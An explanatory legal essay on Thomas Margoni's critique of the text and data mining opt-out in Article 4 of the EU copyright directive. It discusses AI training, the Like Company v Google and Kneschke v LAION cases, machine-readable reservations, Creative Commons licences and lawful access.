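# Thomas Margoni on the opt-out from text and data mining in Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive

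## The Article 4 exception and Margoni's view of it

Thomas Margoni is a research professor of intellectual property law at KU Leuven, in Belgium. He has written, mostly with co-authors, about Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use.

Article 2(2) of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (CDSM Directive) defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. This covers both a linguist who tracks the meaning of a word through a million newspaper pages and a bank that scans the news for signs that a borrower is in trouble.

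Nobody needs permission to read a newspaper, but a computer has to copy a text before it can analyse it, even if only for a moment in working memory. In practice, miners download whole collections, convert the files and clean them up. EU law gives authors an exclusive right over any "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Even a miner who wants only the facts in a text therefore needs either a licence or an exception, which is a rule that allows the use without the rightholder's permission.

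### What Article 4 allows

Article 4 is such an exception. Every member state must let anyone copy works, databases, press publications and computer programs for TDM, whatever its purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

Two conditions apply. The miner must have lawful access to the work, for example through a subscription or because the work is openly available on the web. Under Article 4(3), the use must also be one that "has not been expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner". The paragraph gives one example of an appropriate manner, "machine-readable means", for content that is publicly available online. Most people call such a reservation the opt-out.

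Under Recital 18, the only appropriate way to reserve rights in content that is publicly available online is by machine-readable means, which include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a directive. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding.) In other cases, rightholders can use a contract or a unilateral declaration. A reservation against TDM does not affect other uses of the work, and rightholders may take measures to ensure that miners respect it. Lawyers still dispute what "machine-readable" requires.

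Article 3 contains a second TDM exception, for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. They need lawful access too, but rightholders cannot opt out of Article 3, and no contract can override it. They may also keep their copies for research, including to verify results. Article 3 was the original plan. Negotiators added Article 4 late, after a proposal by the Dutch delegation, to let everybody else mine unless the rightholder opts out.

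Margoni gives his views on this arrangement in several texts. The fullest critique is *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* (2022), which he wrote with Martin Kretschmer, professor of intellectual property law at the University of Glasgow. *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) is an opinion of the European Copyright Society, a group of European copyright scholars, and represents the views of a majority of the society's members. Margoni drafted it with Séverine Dusollier, Kretschmer, Péter Mezei, João Pedro Quintais and Ole-Andreas Rognstad. The society also published a *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in a pending court case. Margoni also contributed to a statement on the opt-out by Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name.

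### Why have an exception at all?

Margoni and Kretschmer think the legislature was wrong to treat text and data mining as something that needs a copyright exception. In their view, mining extracts facts and so takes nothing that copyright covers. Copyright protects an author's expression and leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. This principle appears in international treaties, in the EU's database and software directives and in Recital 9 of the CDSM Directive itself, and the EU's Court of Justice has endorsed it.

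The breadth of the reproduction right is the obstacle to extracting facts by machine. Margoni and Kretschmer describe a protected container with unprotected content. A machine cannot extract the facts without copying the text that contains them, so protection of the text extends to the facts. They call this "a sort of improper syllogism". They think the legislature could have addressed the problem by simply clarifying that extracting unprotected facts and data from protected works does not infringe. They cite Article 14 of the same directive as a model, because it was drafted this way to clarify that digitising works of visual art creates no new rights.

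It matters whether mining is allowed because copyright does not cover it or because an exception applies, since courts read exceptions strictly and an exception for some mining implies that the rest needs permission. The authors' best illustration is an older exception, Article 5(1) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which covers certain temporary copies. The Court of Justice applied it in the two *Infopaq* cases, about a media monitoring service that scanned newspapers, turned the images into searchable text, and kept each search word with the five words on either side of it. The Court held that the temporary copies could qualify for the exception but the final printout could not, and that copying even eleven words might infringe.

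One condition of Article 5(1) is that the temporary copies serve a "lawful use", meaning one that the rightholder has authorised or that the law does not restrict. Before 2019 a miner could argue that analysis was unrestricted. Articles 3 and 4 now treat TDM as needing an exception, so a miner who falls outside both seems to lose the Article 5(1) exception as well. Margoni and Kretschmer call this "odd and probably unforeseen", given that Recital 9 expressly keeps Article 5(1) available for mining. A court could avoid the result by following Recital 9, but the recital does not explain how the "lawful use" condition would then work.

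Their second complaint is that the legislature defined TDM broadly enough to cover nearly all machine learning, but put it inside a narrow exception. Anyone in the EU who wants to develop AI from protected material therefore depends on that exception or a licence. For this reason, Margoni and Kretschmer want to reclassify Articles 3 and 4 as "a property-right approach to the regulation of AI", one that gives the owners of databases and content a say over who may build the technology. They see no sign that the European Commission considered this when it assessed the proposal's impact. The Commission looked at publishers who wanted to license their databases and researchers who wanted to mine them, and largely left aside wider industrial and cultural policy. Article 3 does not help journalists who want to check facts against online archives, for instance. Margoni and Kretschmer contrast the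 EU's approach with that of the United States, where courts apply an open-ended fair use standard, and Japan, which has a TDM exception for any purpose.

Article 4 makes the rules less restrictive by changing the default from opt-in to opt-out, so miners may proceed unless the rightholder has reserved their rights. Margoni and Kretschmer call the change "important, but not sufficient", which arguably undervalues it. Just before, they write that firms, governments and journalists "have to obtain a specific authorisation from rightholders to develop AI", but that is true only of works whose rightholders have made a reservation. How much Article 4 restricts developers depends on how many rightholders opt out and how much of the valuable material they own.

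### The prediction about biased data

The article's best-known prediction shares this dependence. Margoni and Kretschmer expect AI development to cost much more in the EU than elsewhere, because developers there must negotiate licences over vast numbers of works. Large companies can pay, but smaller firms and newcomers may turn to cheaper data, which is often older, less accurate or biased, and produce "second-class AI applications" that discriminate. Or they may buy models already trained in a country where the law permits it, and then nobody in Europe can inspect the training data for bias. A directive meant to encourage innovation would thus favour worse and less accountable systems. Margoni and Kretschmer describe the first scenario as "at least arguable" and the second as plausible. They rely on a 2018 article by Amanda Levendowski about US law for the link between copyright and biased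 data.

The evidence since 2022 bears mainly on the first step, about licences. By January 2025, an opinion from the European Copyright Society described AI training as "already moving to licensing as a default". News publishers and stock image companies were signing deals with technology firms, often exclusive ones. This fits the prediction, but Margoni and Kretschmer both helped draft the opinion, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The opinion also attributes the shift to uncertainty about how to express an opt-out and to other uncertainties, some of them outside the EU, so Article 4 can be at most part of the cause.

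In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of costs, arguing that the opt-out lets the AI sector work without a licence for every piece of content while rightholders keep control of their works. Biga's sympathy for developers is unsurprising given the funding, but the legal point is sound, because developers pay no licence fees for unreserved works. Biga also accepts that an unrestricted exception could bring larger economic gains than the opt-out does, which partly agrees with Margoni and Kretschmer's view.

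None of this shows what European developers train on, or whether their models are more biased as a result. The second scenario is just as hard to test. A European firm may well build on a model trained abroad, but it could do so for many reasons, including the price of computing power. The society's later *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns of something similar, a "licensing economy" in which mostly non-European multinationals supply AI as a service, but it adds no data. The prediction remains a reasonable hypothesis whose first half has some support.

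### Whether Article 4 covers generative AI training

Margoni and Kretschmer published their article in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, and the directive dates from 2019. Whether Article 4 covers the training of models that generate text and images is a separate question. If it does not, a developer needs permission for every protected work it copies in the EU, unless another exception applies, and the opt-out is irrelevant.

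The European Copyright Society accepts, with some qualifications, that Article 4 covers AI training. It first argues that the wording is wide enough, because the information that mining generates "includes but is not limited to" patterns, trends and correlations. It also points to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of AI, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models able to perform many different tasks) to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4(3). This duty would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training such models. The AI Act is good evidence of what the legislature believed in 2024, but weaker evidence of what the words of Article 4 meant in 2019.

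The exception, however, covers only some of the operations in training. It covers copying and extraction, but not making the results of mining available to the public, building a trained model into a product and selling it, or what the product generates for its users. Each of these may separately infringe copyright. The society leaves open the status of "memorisation", where a model retains parts of the works it was trained on. Margoni and Kretschmer argued in 2022 that if a trained model contains a protected fragment, which may be as short as eleven words, an exception covering only reproduction gives the model's maker no right to distribute the model.

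The society applies this to the EU's "three-step test", under which exceptions must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Many authors object that generative AI floods their market with substitutes. In the society's view that harm comes from outputs, so it has no bearing on whether Article 4 covers training, though lost income from licensing datasets for training might. The society presents this as a reading of the law and takes no position on whether the law is desirable. In a footnote it adds that several copyright scholars, including some of its signatories, still dispute treating every fleeting technical copy as a reproduction, which was the starting point of the 2022 article.

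Nicola Lucchi takes the contrary view in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament. Lucchi finds a mismatch between the TDM exceptions, which the legislature designed for analysis, and the training of models that absorb expressive works and produce new ones. The disagreement is about what training takes from a work. The definition of TDM fits easily if training takes statistical regularities, but if it takes expression, both the definition and the argument that mining merely extracts facts fit badly. Margoni and Kretschmer's principle is therefore strongest for a program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, their own example, and weaker for one that can paint a cat in the style of a living illustrator.

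The question is now before the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs news portals in Hungary, alleges that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and reproduced those articles in Gemini's answers. According to the Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), a Budapest court decided on 10 March 2025 to refer the case and asked four questions, two of them about training. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, dates the Grand Chamber hearing to 10 March 2026.

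In his Opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advises the Court of Justice of the European Union to declare both training questions inadmissible, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He reasons that nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers. The European Copyright Society had urged caution on similar grounds, calling the reference "factually murky".

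The Advocate General answers the training questions anyway, for completeness, and concludes that Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works to train a large language model. Much like the society, he reasons that training involves reproduction, that the text, context and purpose of the TDM exception cover it, and that the three-step test does not require a different result. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a summary for IT professionals, he attaches two limits. Developers may not use plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites or get round technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs.

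Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that he will sometimes give "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical matters. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 premises about the market in the Opinion and found that it cites no source for 18 of them. The 34 include the premises that a market for training licences already exists, that free training would reduce licensing revenue, and that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs. Schrepel does not think that lacking a source makes a premise wrong, and calls several of them standard. The premises matter here because lost licensing income is the one harm that the European Copyright Society thought might count against Article 4 under the three-step test. The Advocate General accepts that training licences have a market and still finds no conflict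 with normal exploitation.

The Opinion does not bind the Court. The judges began deliberating in November 2026 and have not yet given judgment. If they follow the Opinion on admissibility, they will decide the case on Gemini's answers alone, and the question of whether Article 4 covers training will have to wait for another reference.

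## What counts as a valid machine-readable reservation

If a reservation is invalid, Article 4 still applies and anyone with lawful access may mine the work. A valid reservation must come from the rightholder, be express, concern mining, and take an appropriate form. The directive does not define "expressly", "appropriate" or "machine-readable".

The leading case is *Kneschke v LAION*, from Hamburg. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, had put a photograph online through the picture agency Bigstock. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit association that compiles datasets for AI research, downloaded the photograph to check whether it matched its caption. LAION then added the caption and web address, but not the photograph itself, to a dataset of almost six billion such pairs, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Bigstock's terms of use forbade visitors to use "automated programs,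 applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content "for any purpose", according to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024).

Kneschke sued for infringement. He lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024, and the Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025, as it announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). Both courts held that the research exception, which has no opt-out, covered the download. The Regional Court therefore did not have to decide whether Bigstock's terms were a valid reservation and only commented on them, but the appeal court did decide the question.

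### Who made the reservation

Article 4(3) requires the rightholder to make the reservation, but Bigstock, not Kneschke, wrote the terms. The appeal court still attributed the agency's statement to Kneschke and treated the agency as a licensee acting within a contract, as Lawenda reports in *Who sets the consent signal* (2026), a study of opt-outs on European websites. GEMA, a German collecting society for music, avoided any doubt on this point. In May 2022 it changed its contracts so that rightholders authorise it to make reservations, according to the Munich Regional Court's judgment against OpenAI (LG München I, *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025*, 2025).

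A reservation is harder to attribute when nobody consciously made it. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites and reached about 3.4 million of them. On the Czech list, 78% of the opt-outs came from a default set by a platform or hosting company. The figure was 71% on the Slovak list and between 15% and 20% on the other three. Many of these opt-outs come from Shoptet, which hosts online shops and preselects a signal refusing AI training, though merchants can change the setting.

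Lawenda considers it an open legal question whether such a default counts as the rightholder's decision. A merchant who leaves the setting alone has arguably adopted it, but many merchants will not know it exists. Some of a shop's content may also belong to someone else, such as the manufacturer who supplied the product photographs. A crawler cannot determine any of this from the signal, so a cautious developer will treat the signal as valid.

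### Whether it is express and concerns mining

An express reservation is one that the rightholder states rather than leaves readers to infer. Margoni and Kretschmer noticed in 2022 that some member states had left the word "express" out of their laws. They warned that a court there might accept a general statement such as "all rights reserved", which would leave only the research exception. They did not name the countries, but Germany is one, since section 44b(3) of its Copyright Act refers only to uses that the rightholder has reserved.

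Publishers have attached "all rights reserved" to their work for generations, mostly without thinking of data mining. If the phrase counted as a valid reservation, miners would again need permission for much of what publishers own, which is the opt-in rule that Article 4 was supposed to replace. Margoni and Kretschmer feared that the opt-out "may very well frustrate" the exception, and accepting this phrase would be the easiest way for that to happen.

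So far, measured by the number of websites, it has not happened. Lawenda, who did not count "all rights reserved" as an opt-out, found opt-outs on 0.7% to 3.8% of the listed sites, with Germany the lowest and the Czech Republic the highest. These are probably underestimates, because the lists come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and omit many sites that block its crawler. Popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, so the share of valuable material under reservation is probably higher.

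National courts must interpret their own law in line with the directive as far as they can, so the missing word should not make "all rights reserved" sufficient. The note "academic uses only" raises a similar question because it refuses commercial use in general without mentioning mining. Margoni and Kretschmer left open whether it restricts Article 4 at all.

A reservation does not have to contain the words "text and data mining". Bigstock's terms did not, but the appeal court held that they covered LAION's download because they banned automated evaluation of the site's content in general, according to the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. However, when the court considered whether the terms were machine-readable, it counted the broad wording against Kneschke, because software would have had to work out that a ban on bots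 included mining.

### Whether its form is appropriate

The directive is least clear about the form a reservation must take. For content publicly available online, Article 4(3) gives machine-readable means only as an example, but Recital 18 requires them. The recital also counts terms and conditions as machine-readable, although lawyers normally write them for people to read.

Since the recital is not binding, one can argue that the article prevails and that any clear statement may be appropriate. If courts follow the recital instead, they still have to decide whether all terms and conditions count or only those that a machine can process.

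Courts in the Netherlands and Denmark have reached different answers, in two cases that were not about AI training. According to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, the Amsterdam District Court treated Recital 18 as a binding instruction in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* (2024), a case about a service that reused publishers' news feeds. The court required no particular technical standard, but automated systems had to be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a ban on scraping or data mining that a company had published as ordinary text in an online policy. *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller's analysis for Open Future, observes that this practically equates being online with being machine-readable.

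National legislatures could have settled more of this. Margoni and Kretschmer asked them to specify, when they transposed the directive, how rightholders should opt out. Lawenda's comparison of five national laws shows how unevenly they did so:

- Germany makes a reservation for online works effective only if it is in machine-readable form.
- Poland, which legislated in 2024, requires an express reservation in a machine-readable format, as defined in its open data act, together with metadata.
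- The Czech Republic and Hungary also require machine-readable means, and Hungary describes the reservation as an objection made in advance.
- Slovakia requires an express reservation but says nothing about its form.

On the national wording alone, a sentence in a website's terms could therefore be a valid reservation in Slovakia but not in Poland, though both countries transposed the same provision. Slovak courts have to read their law in line with the directive, but the dispute over Recital 18 would remain. None of the five provisions, as Lawenda quotes them, names a particular file or tag that a rightholder could rely on.

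### The Hamburg rulings

LAION argued in the Regional Court that Bigstock should have used robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated crawlers which pages they may visit. In 2024 the court was inclined to disagree, suggesting that terms in ordinary language could be machine-readable because large language models can process unstructured text. Lawenda quotes the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, who helped to draft the European Copyright Society's opinion, as calling this view "contrary to Recital 18". The recital mentions terms and conditions by name, so his objection only makes sense if it means terms in a form that machines can process.

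The appeal court set a stricter test, under which software must be able to capture the text and interpret it so that, in Open Future's translation, "in an automated process, the content covered by the reservation is not processed". Keller and others call this "machine-actionable". The court took the idea from the explanatory memorandum in which the German government says that rightholders should be able to refuse mining, but that mining, being automated, should also be able to run automatically.

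The court applied the test to the technology available in the second half of 2021. Kneschke had not shown that software could process Bigstock's terms in this way then, according to *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge. LAION's software could match pictures with captions, but the court did not accept this as evidence that the software could also evaluate terms of use, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

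This approach makes the date of copying decisive. The same sentence on a website might not stop a developer who copied the work in 2021 but might be a valid reservation against one who copies it now. Keller doubts that a court would have decided the same way if the facts had dated from 2025. The ruling is therefore good authority that software must be able to act on a reservation, but weak authority on which reservations meet that standard today. The court itself said that the question is disputed and that the requirement is open to any technology.

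Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. It has not yet ruled. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date. At the hearing, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and explained that the court must refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice.

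The court may never decide what form a reservation must take. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data. If the judges agree, Article 4 does not apply. The reservation would also be irrelevant if they hold that the research exception covers the download.

The Court of Justice may not clarify this soon either. Begoña González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, an article for the law firm Garrigues, expected *Like Company v Google* to influence what counts as an adequate reservation. The case is less likely to do so if the judges follow Szpunar's advice to declare the questions about training inadmissible.

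### Should plain language count?

Haralambos Marmanis, the chief technology officer of Copyright Clearance Center, argues that a reservation can be written in plain language in an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. His employer sells copyright licences, so it gains if reservations are easy to make. Marmanis contends that any accessible, unencrypted text is machine-readable. A crawler already extracts a page's title, headings and image descriptions, so it could also look for a sentence refusing permission and discard the page if it finds one. In his view, developers who ignore such sentences do so by choice.

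This argument has become stronger as language models have improved. A company that sells a model able to summarise contracts can hardly claim that its software cannot understand a one-line ban. González Otero points out that robots.txt works only for people who control a website, which many artists do not. Those artists can usually still write a plain-language reservation next to their work.

The case against treating natural-language terms as machine-readable is mostly about scale. LAION told the appeal court that software must be able to find a restriction, understand it and classify it correctly, without risk of misinterpretation. González Otero adds that a language model's reading of a text is probabilistic, so nobody could verify that a developer had complied. A developer and a rightholder might run the same terms through two models and get different answers. For instance, it is unclear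 whether a ban on "commercial scraping" covers a company that trains a free model.

Checking websites' terms for reservations would also take crawlers a lot of work for few extra opt-outs. Terms are usually on a separate page, which a crawler would have to find, fetch and interpret in any language. Lawenda found that 67.8% of German sites link to a terms page, but that reservations appearing only there would add only about 5% to the number of opt-outs. However, Lawenda counted websites rather than works, and a single picture agency such as Bigstock may hold millions of works.

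Lawenda's checks give some idea of the error rate. A program flagged 59 terms pages as containing an opt-out, and a second reading by a language model confirmed 54. A similar check of signals outside terms pages, nearly all of them in robots.txt, confirmed 120 of 121. Plain language was thus harder to classify. The language model's second reading somewhat supports Marmanis's claim that machines can now classify it, though nobody measured how often that model was wrong.

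On balance, the argument that machines cannot read terms was good in 2021 but is weak in 2026. Ambiguity and cost are better objections, though they apply much less to a short ban that mentions mining than to Bigstock's broad one. A court applying the Hamburg test today could reasonably accept a clear ban, but neither developers nor rightholders can count on that.

### Four statements compared

Suppose a photographer publishes a picture on her own website in 2026, so there is no doubt about who made the reservation. She could use any of four statements.

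| Statement | Express? | Concerns mining? | Machine-readable? | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All rights reserved" below the picture | Probably not | Only by implication | Software can find it but must guess its scope | No, but probably invalid |
| "You may not use this site for text and data mining" in the terms | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A robots.txt rule that tells one AI company's crawler to stay away | Arguably | By implication, for that crawler | Yes | The form largely, the scope not |
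| A metadata tag that reserves text and data mining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |

Marmanis thinks a crawler could easily stop when it finds "all rights reserved", though he does not recommend the phrase as a solution. He may be right about the software, but being easy to find does not make the phrase an express reservation of mining. The phrase is even weaker when it appears further from the work. A reader of the interview describes people who put it on a social media profile and believe it protects everything they publish elsewhere.

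The ban in the terms is clear to any human reader. It would be valid under the Danish court's reasoning, while the Hamburg appeal court would ask whether software could reliably act on it at the time of copying. In Poland it would probably be invalid because it has no metadata.

Software can process robots.txt, and the Budapest Court of Appeal treated it as a machine-readable objection in a case about search indexing. The photographer's rule is harder to interpret because it is an instruction not to visit, with no mention of mining, and it names only one crawler. The Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file that excluded only certain AI crawlers insufficient, so the photographer's rule might bind only the company it names.

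The metadata tag is the safest choice, because it states the reservation in terms of mining and Recital 18 lists metadata as machine-readable. It also comes closest to what Polish law requires. But a tag in her web page's code is not carried over when someone copies the picture to another site, so she would do better to put the reservation in the image file as well.

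## What a reservation changes for licences, research and lawful access

A valid reservation removes a work from the Article 4 exception. Anyone who wants to copy the work for mining then needs permission, unless another exception applies. A reservation does not automatically bring in money, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* (2025) points out. A developer who finds a reservation can ask for a licence or leave the work out.

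A university can still mine reserved works for scientific research under Article 3. Most member states also have broader research exceptions of their own, according to COMMUNIA's *The Post DSM Copyright Report* (2026). If Margoni and Kretschmer are right that miners outside Articles 3 and 4 can no longer use the older exception for temporary copies, a reservation also indirectly removes that exception for miners whom Article 3 doesn't cover.

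### The 2022 decision chart

Margoni and Kretschmer turned these rules into a chart for someone who wants to know whether they may mine a work. It has four main questions:

1. Does the mining involve a reproduction? If not, copyright does not restrict it. Few miners can stop here, since even fleeting copies count.
2. Has the rightholder reserved Article 4?
3. Is there a licence?
4. If so, is it a Creative Commons licence, one of the standard licences that let anyone reuse a work on conditions such as crediting the author?

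The table applies the chart to some common cases. It assumes that the miner makes copies and has lawful access.

| Licence on the work | May a company mine it if it is not reserved? | May a company mine it if it is reserved? | May a university mine it for research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, under Article 4 | No | Yes, under Article 3 |
| CC BY, which requires credit | Yes, under Article 4 | Yes, under the licence | Yes |
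| CC BY-NC, which also bars commercial use | Yes, under Article 4 | Only non-commercially | Yes |
| A publisher's licence for "academic uses only" | Unclear | Only as the licence allows | Yes |

### Can an ordinary licence term narrow Article 4?

The answer "unclear" in the last row is Margoni and Kretschmer's own. Suppose a company subscribes to a database under a licence for "academic uses only" that doesn't mention mining, and the publisher has made no other statement. They ask whether only an express reservation can restrict the Article 4 exception, or whether a licence term like this one can too.

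Article 7(1) of the directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the exception in Article 3, but it does not do the same for Article 4. In their working paper, Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) wrote that it protected both, which would mean that no contract could narrow either exception. The 2022 article corrects this and mentions only Article 3, which leaves open whether a contract can narrow the exception in Article 4.

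The main argument against narrowing the exception is that Article 4(3) requires the rightholder to reserve the use "expressly". That word would have little effect if any restrictive licence term were enough.

If "academic uses only" is not an express reservation, Article 4 still applies and the company does not infringe copyright by mining. But the company has promised to use the database only for academic purposes, and Article 7(1) does not release it from that promise, so the publisher could sue for breach of contract. The publisher could not bring that claim against someone who found the same phrase on an open web page and never agreed to it.

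### Why a Creative Commons licence is not a reservation

Some Creative Commons licences also bar commercial use (NonCommercial, or NC) or the sharing of adapted versions (NoDerivatives, or ND). In December 2021, Lazarova, Margoni and six others argued in *Creative Commons Statement on the Opt-Out Exception Regime* that no term of these licences can count as a reservation under Article 4.

Their first argument relies on the text of section 2(a)(2) of the CC BY 4.0 licence, under which the licence does not apply where an exception covers the use, and the user need not comply with its terms. Article 4 is such an exception because it is titled as one and frees specific uses from the need for permission. Someone who mines under Article 4 therefore does not need the licence and is not bound by the NC term.

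The second argument is about the purpose of Creative Commons licences, which are designed to permit more than copyright does by default. If an author publishes a picture online with no licence and no reservation, anyone may mine it. The contributors write that it would be an "incongruous result" if an author who added a licence in order to share more ended up with a more restrictive regime.

The statement uses CC BY-NC as its example. Suppose a company wants to train a commercial model on a photograph under this licence. If the photographer has made no separate reservation, the company can mine the photograph under Article 4 and ignore the non-commercial term.

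If the photographer has reserved her rights, for example in the image's metadata, the company cannot rely on Article 4 and needs permission. Her licence permits only non-commercial use, so the company must negotiate or do without the photograph. Anyone may still mine it non-commercially. She granted that permission irrevocably, and in the contributors' view a reservation cannot withdraw it, because a reservation only makes Article 4 unavailable.

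For the same reason, a reservation is nearly useless on a CC BY work. The licence allows commercial copying, so a company that can't use the Article 4 exception can rely on the licence instead, though it must credit the author if it shares an adaptation. CC BY-ND also lets a company mine a reserved work commercially, as long as the result is not an adaptation. An author who wants both a Creative Commons licence and protection from commercial mining should therefore choose an NC licence and add a reservation.

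### Does "non-commercial" signal an objection to commercial training?

Many authors surely choose an NC licence because they do not want companies to profit from their work for free. They may be surprised that a company can train a commercial model on that work. One could argue that the NC term already expresses their objection and that a court should respect it.

The textual argument does not fully resolve this. Article 4 applies only if there is no reservation, so one cannot assume that it applies in order to show that the NC term is not a reservation. The contributors come close to doing this when they conclude that the licence's wording is "irrelevant" because an exception covers the use. A document can also be evidence of what its author wants, even if it has no effect as a licence.

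A better answer is Section 8 of the licence, which states that nobody should interpret the licence to restrict any use that people could lawfully make without permission. An author who adopts the licence also adopts this sentence, so it is hard to read the licence as expressly reserving mining. The Hamburg appeal court did read a ban on bots "for any purpose" as covering mining, but that ban was about automated use and came with no such disclaimer. The NC term limits only what the licence permits, so it does not prevent commercial mining under Article 4, just as it does not prevent a commercial magazine from quoting the work under the quotation exception.

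The contributors' conclusion is therefore right, though section 8 and the purpose of the licences support it better than the claim that the licence never applies. Their view does not bind the courts. It does authors little harm, since anyone who objects to commercial training can add a reservation to an NC licence. Authors who chose CC BY have more reason to complain, because they cannot withdraw the permission, which many of them gave before anyone trained generative models.

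### Lawful access

Articles 3 and 4 both require lawful access, which the directive does not define. Recital 14 mentions open access policies, contracts such as subscriptions, "other lawful means" and content freely available online.

In July 2026, the European Copyright Society published an opinion by Margoni, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), *The concept of lawful access and its implications for user freedoms*. Its main recommendation, according to their summary on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, is that courts should not equate lawfulness with the rightholder's authorisation. An exception lets people act without authorisation, so requiring authorisation before they could rely on it would make the exception circular and leave it with no practical effect.

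The authors see this risk in earlier decisions of the Court of Justice. In *ACI Adam* (2014), for example, the Court held that the private copying exception covers only copies made from a lawful source.

They also want to keep some limits on access. Where the law does not settle whether access is lawful, they recommend looking at the context, including whether the content is freely available online, what the user knew and whether the purpose is commercial. This assessment must stay within "hard boundaries", which include effective technical protection, such as a paywall, and "valid and enforceable contractual provisions or rights reservations".

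The reference to contracts affects the question that the 2022 chart left open. If an enforceable contract term limits lawful access, a company that subscribes for "academic uses only" and mines commercially might lose the Article 4 exception altogether, as well as breaching its contract. The publisher would not have to mention mining, which would largely defeat the requirement of an express reservation.

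A court could avoid this by distinguishing access from use. A subscriber who logs in with its own password has lawful access, whatever it does with the articles afterwards. This reading fits the wording of Article 4 better, but the authors do not draw the distinction in their summary.

### Can a reservation make access unlawful?

The reference to reservations is harder to reconcile with the 2021 statement that a reservation applies only within Article 4. If a reservation made access unlawful, a newspaper could stop a university from relying on Article 3 by reserving the rights in its articles, even though Article 3 has no opt-out.

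The two texts are compatible if "valid and enforceable" means enforceable against the particular person doing the mining. Article 4(3) makes a reservation enforceable against a company that relies on Article 4, but nothing in the directive makes it enforceable against a university that relies on Article 3, and Recital 18 leaves the research exception intact.

Other parts of the 2026 summary support this reading. The authors treat contractual restrictions as a boundary only "where not overridden by mandatory law", and they want courts to interpret lawful access so that Article 3 remains effective. They probably did not mean to abandon the 2021 position, which Margoni helped write. But the summary does not say outright that reservations have no effect on Article 3, and a publisher could quote the phrase about hard boundaries against a university.

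Before co-writing the opinion, Tatiana Synodinou wrote with Giorgos Vrakas in *Lawful Access as a Gatekeeper for TDM in the EU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the opt-out arguably turns lawful access into "a two-step requirement", in which the miner must access the work legitimately and also check that nobody has reserved it. They thought this created uncertainty for both researchers and AI developers.

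The second step adds nothing for Article 4, because Article 4(3) already excludes reserved works. For Article 3, it risks introducing an opt-out that the legislature left out. It would be clearer to keep the two conditions separate, so that lawful access concerns how the miner got access to the work and a reservation concerns only whether Article 4 covers the mining.

### What researchers can still do

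On this reading, a university historian can mine a newspaper archive for research even if the newspaper has reserved its rights. Any clause in the university's subscription contract that forbids such mining is unenforceable.

Technical locks are a bigger obstacle, because Article 3 does not allow researchers to break them. If the rightholder does not help voluntarily, researchers have to rely on the member state to intervene, through a mechanism that Margoni and Kretschmer call "highly ineffective". They report that users in the United Kingdom had filed only 11 complaints since 2003. Nine failed because the procedure excludes computer programs, and only one led to a solution, which was voluntary. A publisher can therefore use technical locks to keep researchers out in practice, even though it cannot opt out of Article 3.

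Reservations have their full effect on researchers who cannot use Article 3. In *An EU Copyright Framework for Research*, a European Copyright Society opinion that Margoni helped to draft, Sganga, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that individuals without an institution seem to fall outside that article. Investigative journalists seem to as well. Both groups depend on Article 4, so a reservation stops them from mining a work unless a national exception or a licence allows it.

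Even researchers who can use Article 3 may not know which works they can lawfully access. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era* drew on interviews with research organisations, heritage institutions, publishers and experts, and found uncertainty about whether subscriptions, licensed collections and freely available content qualify as lawful access.

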